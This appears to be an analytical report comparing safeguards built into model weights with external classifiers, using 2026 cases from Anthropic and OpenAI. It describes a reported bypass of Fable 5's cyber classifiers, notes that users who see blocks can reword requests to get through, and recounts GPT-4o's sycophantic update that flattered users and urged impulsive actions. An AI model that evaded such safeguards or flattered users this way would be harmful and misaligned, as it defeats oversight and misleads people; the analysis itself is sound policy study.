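Developers put some safeguards inside the model, so it isn't a general rule that safeguards sit outside instead. They train models to refuse, and Anthropic has left out training that would probably have made its models better at cyber tasks. For the strictest limits, it is more accurate to say that developers use safeguards outside the model in addition to those inside it.

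Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Later that month, it found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all the cyber tests it reported. Anthropic kept the same policy on what to block but temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on false positives. The change in protection it announced for a more dangerous Opus model was therefore outside the model's weights. A developer could hardly promise that a change would be temporary if it had filtered knowledge out of the model.

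Some evidence that Anthropic does loosen its safeguards came two months later. Help Net Security reports that, in early testing, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said protection was equally robust. The tunability explanation predicts this, although both the count and the claim of equal protection come from Anthropic.

It is still fair to say that developers use other safeguards instead of removing knowledge from their models. The Forum says developers rely more on other measures, and the companies describe no large effort to remove biological or cyber knowledge from their hosted models. The in-weight measures they have accepted were relatively easy to adopt. Refusal training is part of post-training, and leaving out cyber tasks takes less work than adding them. Filtering takes extra work and is hard to reverse, which may matter more to developers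 than whether a safeguard is in the weights.

A later decision by Anthropic shows that a developer will sometimes accept a considerable delay to change the weights. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its training data and environments, so that the model would be better aligned, and to strengthen security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart.

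This is a counterexample to the idea that developers avoid expensive safety work inside the model, but a weaker one for safeguards that bring only costs, because better alignment can also make a model more reliable for users. Much of the work was also outside the model. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects that included monitoring and security, and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect the weights from theft.

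### What company documents leave out

These documents can make external safeguards seem more dominant than they are. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, with less than one on the training data and process and about six on tests of the cyber safeguards. The description of training also changes little between releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between that section of the Mythos 5.2 system card and earlier versions. A developer could therefore filter its data more strictly for a new model without readers noticing.

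Developers have ordinary reasons to say more about their classifiers than about what they leave out of training data. Classifiers sometimes block customers, so developers have to explain what they block and how to apply for an exemption. Customers never directly encounter a missing training document, and competitors would like to know how developers choose their data.

External safeguards are also easier to count. A probe, a classifier, a fallback and an exemption programme can count as four measures although they work as one system, while refusal training counts as one even when it covers dozens of subjects. Three-quarters of the rows in the table of disclosed measures describe external safeguards, but that proportion does not measure how much harm each kind prevents.

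The companies also choose which results to publish, and Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. Almost all the evidence on deliberate reductions comes from Anthropic, because it discloses more than its competitors about the cyber abilities it tried to limit. But it has not published a basic comparison of Opus 4.7's cyber and programming scores with those of a version trained without the reduction. That comparison would make its experiment with the model far more informative.

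## The same model sold with different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that blocked requests on several topics. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for a small group of vetted security organisations. Anthropic has since retuned the classifiers repeatedly, so the pair is close to a natural experiment on how easily safeguards can be adjusted. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic sells no third version with equivalent restrictions trained into the weights. OpenAI's cyber models help fill that gap, since OpenAI trained separate versions that refuse less.

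### Two products from one set of weights

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. The cyber classifiers cover exploit writing and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. The biology classifiers were even broader, and at launch they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

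Anthropic was worried, for example, by the ability of Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The models outperformed specialised protein models without any training on the task. This skill is useful for gene therapies, which use viruses to deliver treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The ability apparently came from general biological reasoning, so leaving the task out of training would not have prevented it.

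Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can use different combinations of them for different customers. Its security partners received the model without the cyber safeguards. It planned a version for selected biologists that kept the cyber safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones. One set of weights can serve all these groups, and one assessment of the model's alignment covers both Fable and Mythos. The two products cost the same per token, so their prices don't show how much customers would pay for fewer restrictions.

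At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in all the others. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the 5% figure includes justified blocks, so false positives must have affected fewer sessions. A session can also contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 4.9% of sessions would include at least one fallback. The launch figure therefore can't be compared directly with the refusal rates Anthropic published for its earlier classifiers, which count single exchanges or conversations.

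Security professionals probably met fallbacks more often than the average user. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were one expert's first impressions, but they fit Anthropic's admission that it tuned the safeguards conservatively. The network engineer asking about malware could expect fallbacks too.

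The next version of the pair gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says only that interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. If none of the gap is due to chance, the safeguards must have affected at least 5% of the attempts, since each fallback can turn at most one success into a failure. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. The loss resembles a safety tax, except that Anthropic can spare chosen customers from it by giving them Mythos.

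### Retuning with and without a new version

Anthropic announced four rounds of changes to Fable's safeguards between June and November, two of which applied to an unchanged model. Those two are better evidence of how tunable the safeguards are, because a new version also has new weights and abilities, which could affect how often the classifiers intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Model weights | Effect reported by Anthropic |
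|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | New cyber classifier for Fable 5 | Unchanged | Blocks one bypass in over 99% of cases, with more false positives in coding |
| August 7 | New rules and classifier for biology on Fable 5 | Unchanged | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with revised cyber rules | New version | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | New version | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

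The June change made the safeguards stricter, although Fable 5 already had a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic trained the new classifier within weeks, after a reported bypass and a government order that led it to suspend both models. It concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In July some users complained that the model had become less capable, but paddo says an outside benchmarking firm traced the change within a day to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so the firm must have inferred this from the model's behaviour.

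The August change loosened the safeguards. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Then it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across the company's products in testing. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and give clinicians more help. By then Anthropic had also switched the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, which also required no retraining of Fable.

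Anthropic reported the same 85% reduction twice, both times relative to the safeguards at launch. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, and in September, more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

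Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because, it says, waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". This fits the option argument well, since a crude safeguard is more acceptable if its developer expects to replace it soon, and Anthropic did replace this one 59 days after launch. But Anthropic compares its choice only with a later launch with better safeguards, not with filtering biology out of the training data or stricter refusal training. Its explanation therefore accounts for the breadth of the first classifier better than for the decision to use a classifier at all.

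The September figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic released a new model, improved the classifiers and relaxed a rule at the same time. It described the result both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. These are different measures. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software flaws. Blocks on those requests count as false positives only because of that decision.

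Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the strict classifier from June, so some of the improvement may have reversed that tightening. But the system card says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. It also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. The new rules or the better classifiers must have more than made up for the extra blocks from that wider margin.

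Customers may have received the cyber improvements later than was technically necessary. Anthropic applied its biology update to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but it announced the cyber update only for Fable 5.1. Programmers affected by the June classifier's extra false positives therefore seem to have waited two months for a general loosening. A developer that can retune a safeguard at any time may still hold the improvement until a product launch.

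Help Net Security breaks down Fable 5.2's 55% reduction in blocks into about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If these were the only categories, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Two successive cuts of 60% would leave cyber blocks 84% below their level on Fable 5, but that figure is only illustrative because the September estimate covers Claude Code, while the November one also covers Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product.

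Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, and they are relative. The company does not give the number of requests behind each percentage or say how many harmful requests each new classifier missed, so the percentages alone can't show whether it did more than raise the threshold for flagging a request. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported no evidence of a bypass in its most severe category, which is some reason to think it did. But customers have to rely on Anthropic's summary of that work, and a system can resist severe bypasses while allowing less severe ones.

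The history still supports the main prediction of the tunability explanation. Anthropic tightened one classifier and loosened another between model releases, without retraining the model its customers used. Both changes involved training a new classifier, which is harder than adjusting a number. The biology update took weeks of expert work, so a fair comparison of the two kinds of safeguard would weigh that effort against the effort of retraining refusals.

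### OpenAI's separately trained models

OpenAI also relaxes external safeguards for customers it trusts. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. Classifiers block members' requests less often. However, OpenAI had been giving its models cybersecurity-specific safety training since GPT-5.2, and changing an account's permissions doesn't remove refusals a model has learned.

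For its highest tiers of access, OpenAI therefore changed the weights. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on April 14, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. The training also added skills, including analyzing compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, also a separately trained model, followed on May 7. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says OpenAI "primarily trained" it to be more permissive and did not intend to increase its cyber capability significantly.

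OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for code that exploited the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 might trigger a classifier, or it might decline and offer a safe way to check for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but declined to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on the practice server. Loosening the classifiers was enough to get the test exploit, but the tool for attacking live targets required a model with different training.

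The clearest figures are for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released in August and built from GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI also reorganised its access programme, now called Daybreak. Customers in the Blue tier get Sol without its external cyber guardrails, and those in the Red tier get the specially trained models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests, such as requests to bypass a login system, that each model responded to.

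| Model | What differs from ordinary access to Sol | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue tier | External cyber guardrails removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red tier | Older model, trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red tier | Sol with further training, including to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the external guardrails allowed Sol to complete only 5 more requests in every 1,000, while further training allowed 930 more. Most of the restriction on these requests was therefore in the weights, which makes this one of the strongest counter-examples to the claim that developers put cost-only safeguards outside the weights. OpenAI chose requests that Sol was especially likely to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about routine defensive work, for which the company recommends the Blue tier. The published examples are also plain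 requests with no apparent attempt at a bypass, and external guardrails could contribute much more when an attacker disguises a request.

The extra training had mixed effects on ability. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding unknown ones. But it did worse than Sol on a combined test of finding flaws and reporting them, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concluded that the main change was in the model's willingness to comply. OpenAI's figures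 support this, since Sol already had many of the skills it refused to use.

In exchange, OpenAI has to maintain another model, fine-tuning a version for each new base model and testing it separately. Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, it checked whether the extra training had pushed the model past the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, lists the model with its own fixed version and rate limits. OpenAI's announcements don't include the cost of this work. Fine-tuning generally takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so repeated testing and support may cost more than the fine-tuning.

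A badly placed refusal boundary is also hard to correct. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, although OpenAI had built it mainly to refuse less. Three months after releasing it, OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the answer to those complaints.

OpenAI wasn't clearly slower than Anthropic to change its safeguards, though. It released or updated a permissive cyber model on April 14, May 7, June 22 and August 10, at intervals of 23, 46 and 49 days. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology classifier 59 days after launch. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because its permissive models went to vetted customers who would tolerate an uneven preview, while Anthropic changed a safeguard for the general public. It still suggests that a large developer can retrain refusals every month or two. External safeguards help more by avoiding the need for a second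 model than by allowing faster changes.

OpenAI may have needed a second model, when Anthropic did not, because the two companies train refusals differently. Sol declined 98% of OpenAI's advanced test requests even without external guardrails. Anthropic also trains Mythos to refuse malicious requests, but its vetted users can apparently do their work with the same weights once the classifiers are relaxed. These two cases suggest that serving everyone with one set of weights gets harder as a developer relies more on refusal training to block dangerous but legitimate work, though the companies used different tests.

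### A limit that Mythos users cannot remove

Anthropic also built a restriction into the weights that Fable and Mythos share. Help Net Security reports that while training version 5.2, the company limited how much the model improved at skills that could accelerate AI development, such as designing better language models and making code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic says version 5.2 does this work about as well as Opus 5.5, and that the limits did not harm related abilities such as programming.

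This is a counter-example to the general claim and weakens the capability-protection explanation. If Anthropic is right, it held back particular skills without damaging the most closely related commercial skill. thezvi offers slight indirect support, noting that the research organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. But an early version can differ in many ways, and Anthropic has not published a comparison of two otherwise identical models.

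The limit may be easier to accept than a similar one in biology. Few ordinary customers design language models, and those who do may compete with Anthropic, so the company loses less by withholding these skills and has less reason to create an exemption. A vetted biologist can apply for Mythos and regain access to biology, but Mythos can't provide skills in language model design because its shared weights never acquired them.

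### What the external route costs customers

Anthropic or OpenAI has to decide which customers to trust before it restores a blocked capability to them. Admitting the members of a profession one at a time takes months, even though the software change is quick. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies could join its biology programme within weeks. By September 1 it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. Its Cyber Verification Program still offered only less capable models with reduced safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organisations in the United States.

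Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded. The company also offers some of Mythos's ability without vetting each customer for full access. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, even if they aren't in the cyber programme. The product itself restricts the model to defensive work.

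OpenAI applies similar checks in Daybreak's Blue tier, where it removes external guardrails, and its Red tier, where it supplies a different model. Members of both tiers have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal statements about their work. From September 1, individual members also needed a hardware security key, a physical login device. Giving some people more dangerous abilities therefore requires identity checks, wherever the safeguard sits. A developer that filtered those abilities out for everyone wouldn't need the checks.

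Data retention is a more distinctive drawback. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Many businesses had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The data helps Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives, which helps it tune the classifiers.

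Some businesses can't easily allow that. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* treats the retention rule as a risk for companies that buy AI services. It points out that the 30-day period matches the one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and raises the concern that safety monitoring could be linked to possible government access. The concern is about how the rules might interact, and Forrester offers no evidence that officials have read customers' data.

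In September, Anthropic offered a way around the problem called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, where automated monitoring runs, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. By November the system was in private testing with companies including Stripe and Salesforce, while other customers were still subject to the 30-day rule. Fine-tuned models don't avoid this problem, since OpenAI warned in April that access to its permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention.

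Blocks can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in customers using several models, and he gave no numbers. Leaving Claude also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that security professionals face high refusal rates from several leading developers' models.

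Anthropic also had costs. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic has not said what their work cost, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its classifiers were cheaper to build and maintain than OpenAI's additional models.

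## Failures, repairs and who answers for them

The attribution explanation predicts that developers can trace a fault more easily when it lies outside the weights. Three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this only in part. Anthropic easily located a faulty classifier, but the repair wasn't clearly quicker than OpenAI's repair of a fault in the weights and didn't settle who was to blame.

### A fault in GPT-4o's weights

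In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The incident is relevant to who should answer for a failure because the fault lay in what the model had learned, even though no attacker was involved and no safeguard against misuse had failed.

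OpenAI describes how it makes such updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in one model. During training, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These signals might measure whether an answer is correct or whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

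Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part" and said it had no evidence that memory made the model more sycophantic in general.

Such a fault is hard to trace, as an invented example shows. Suppose training scores a frank answer 1.0 points above a flattering one, and three changes each reduce this lead by 0.4. With any one change, the frank answer is still 0.6 ahead, so engineers who test each change separately find nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer is 0.2 ahead and training favours it. Removing any one of the three would put the frank answer back in front, so engineers couldn't single out one as the cause. Three changes can be combined in eight ways and five changes in 32, and each combination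 needs its own training run. Engineers can test combinations of external safeguards without retraining, just by switching them on and off.

OpenAI was much more definite about its decision to release the update. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but none of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the positive results over the testers' doubts and later described this as "the wrong call".

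OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Even for this fault, the quickest remedy was outside the weights, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because it still had the old weights, it didn't need to know which change was at fault, but it had to withdraw the whole update, including anything in it that worked.

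OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote "We fell short" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account also cited the combination of training changes and described the testers' doubts. OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even if its measurements looked good. This promise corrects the review process, and it would help with a future fault even if no one could trace that fault to a particular reward signal.

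### The bypass of Fable 5's classifiers

Within days of Claude Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past its cyber safeguards. The bypass let the model identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the bypass with US officials as part of a broader concern about advanced models.

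On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government said little in public about its reasons. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government was concerned that the guardrails could be bypassed, giving Fable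 the capabilities of Mythos. A senior official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the concerns and damaged the government's trust, which would make the company's conduct at least as important as the classifier.

Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. It said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt releases of new advanced models. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

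Anthropic also argued that the bypass reached only into its safety margin of probably harmless requests. If so, the outermost part of the safeguard had failed, but the dangerous capabilities were still out of reach. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this reading because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks before. But it also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

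The repair involved one component, the stricter June classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic does not say how much of that time it spent on the classifier and how much on reviewing the evidence with officials.

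The attribution explanation, in the engineer's sense of finding the fault, predicts this. But the support is weaker than it looks, because Amazon had supplied a report of what worked, while nobody gave OpenAI a comparable account of what had gone wrong in GPT-4o's training. If someone reported a bypass of a model's refusal training, the developer could reproduce that too, but the repair would differ because it would mean training the main model again.

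Keeping the classifier separate from the model also did not narrow the order. The order covered Mythos 5 too, although Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on that model for its security partners, so a better classifier for Fable could hardly have fully resolved the government's concern. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. Officials seem to have been reacting to what these models could do as well as to a fault in one safeguard.

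A drawback of external safeguards is that the model keeps its full ability for the customers who may use it, so a serious bypass could expose that ability to everyone else. If a developer has removed the knowledge from the weights, someone who gets past the remaining safeguards gains access to less of it. A regulator who doubts an external classifier therefore has a reason to restrict the whole product, even if engineers can repair the classifier separately.

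Neither side accepted blame when the controls ended. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic thanked its users for their patience but still described the bypass as minor. It attributed much of the uncertainty to the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four questions:

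- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have prevented part of the dispute, but it would not have resolved the official's complaint about how the company behaved after learning of the problem.

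### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that it hid from users. When someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable would give a weaker answer without saying so. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. According to the original passage, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted before Anthropic rewrote it, the safeguard would work through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)".

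These methods act at different points:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering changes the model's activations while it computes an answer. In the usual form, software replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a list of numbers associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. If α is zero, the model works normally.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone. Developers often store these weights separately, so that they can attach them for some requests and not for others.

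Prompt modification and steering are external safeguards because they leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it adds or alters weights that the developer can later detach. The phrase "such as" leaves it unclear which of the methods Anthropic used at launch. The revised card describes the original version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That wording suggests that Anthropic applied the limit while the model was in use, rather than building it permanently into the weights that Fable and Mythos share. The speed with which Anthropic replaced the limit also suggests this.

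Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but users could not tell whether they were affected. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, secretly limits three of them and answers 5% of the others badly for ordinary reasons. A user who gets a bad answer then has about a 1 in 170 chance of having met the hidden limit, so almost everyone who suspected the safeguard would be wrong. People who develop language models for a living would have more reason to suspect it, but no better way to check.

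Even after the disclosure, outsiders disagreed about how the safeguard worked. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that Anthropic had silently passed requests to a less capable system, but the launch version of the card had said that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The biology and cybersecurity classifiers caused no such confusion, because users saw a notice that another model had answered.

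Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict Fable and called its visible safeguards intellectually consistent. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to changing the model or its input without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests openly.

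Anthropic soon did so. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. By June 11, two days after the launch, the company had revised the system card and changed the safeguard so that it visibly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and gave API customers a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

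Hiding the limits had made them harder to evade, because people who see a block know they have triggered a classifier and can reword the request until it gets through. With visible blocks, the developer may need to block a wider range of requests, and Anthropic warned of more false positives as it refined the classifiers. It had justified the restriction itself as a way to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and later also mentioned keeping foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States.

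Anthropic's staff, unlike its customers, knew that the safeguard existed and could compare the model with and without it, so they could trace a side effect to it. According to the revised Anthropic system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company also monitored as a possible sign of distress in the model. The card reports that the launched version did not increase these signs.

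Placing a safeguard outside the weights helps customers identify the cause of a failure only if they can see the safeguard act. They also need to see when a limit in the weights affects an answer. Anthropic disclosed that it had held back version 5.2's skills in AI development during training, but a user who gets a poor answer on the subject receives no notice that the limit was the reason. A developer can add such a notice to a classifier, because the classifier decides on each request separately.

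### Speed and scope of the repairs

External safeguards did not have a clear advantage in speed.

| Incident | Time to repair | Method | Lasting cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days after OpenAI recognised the fault | Return to the previous weights | Loss of the whole update |
| Fable 5 bypass | 19 days without the product; time spent on the classifier not published | New classifier | More false positives in coding |
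| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | Two days after launch | Visible fallback to another model | Possibly more false positives |

OpenAI could act quickly because it had an older version without the fault and needed nobody's approval. Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so there was no earlier version to restore. Restoring old weights also fixes only faults that an update introduced. If attackers find a new way around a model's refusals, the previous version probably has the same weakness, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a safeguard outside it.

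The scope of the repairs supports the attribution explanation better. Anthropic replaced the hidden limit and later a classifier while keeping the model that customers had chosen. OpenAI had to roll back its whole update to remove the fault, and its published explanation of the cause was still tentative a week after the release. But people outside Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was and who had handled it badly, whereas only OpenAI could be responsible for GPT-4o's training. This matches the earlier distinction between locating a fault and deciding who answers for it. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the government intervened in only one of the incidents and had its own reasons for concern about cyber capabilities.

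### Responsibility inside the companies

Developers might also prefer external safeguards because they let one team blame another. The three incidents provide almost no evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted or denied fault as companies and did not name the team or person responsible in their accounts. Companies often leave such details out of public reports, so they may still have assigned blame in private.

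OpenAI comes closest to describing an internal disagreement. Its expert testers had doubts, but the measurements looked good, and the company relied on the measurements. It does not say who made that decision, whether the testers objected to it, or whether the people who designed the new reward signal had to answer for the result. Its promise to give testers' judgement more weight suggests that it attributed the failure more to the decision process than to any team's work on the model.

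The idea that separate safeguards spread blame among teams is inferred mainly from Widder and Nafus's interviews with AI engineers. Those interviews did not compare people who train models with people who build the classifiers around them. Teams could also have the opposite incentive. A team that runs a visible classifier is an obvious target for complaints about every false positive, so its manager might be glad to see more refusals trained into the model. To find out which incentive is stronger, researchers would need to interview both teams about the same failure, or see internal incident records that show who had to make the repair and who had approved the release.

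## Safeguards for models whose weights are published

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could replace the classifier around Fable 5, because both companies ran the models on their own servers. A developer that has published its weights can do neither. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them using or sharing their copies.

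Open-weight models therefore help to test why hosted developers prefer external safeguards. If the main reason is convenience, publishers of open weights would be expected to go without safeguards often, but to build them into the weights when they strongly want the protection. The evidence is mixed. Several publishers do extra safety work on the weights, but mostly of kinds that have few drawbacks for them.

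### Why both kinds of safeguard weaken

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to run a classifier with it. The network engineer could download a model and ask about malware with no classifier, account check or record of her questions, and so could an attacker. The publisher also doesn't see the traffic, so it can't spot a new bypass, ban the account behind it or count false positives, and it has little data for tuning a safeguard.

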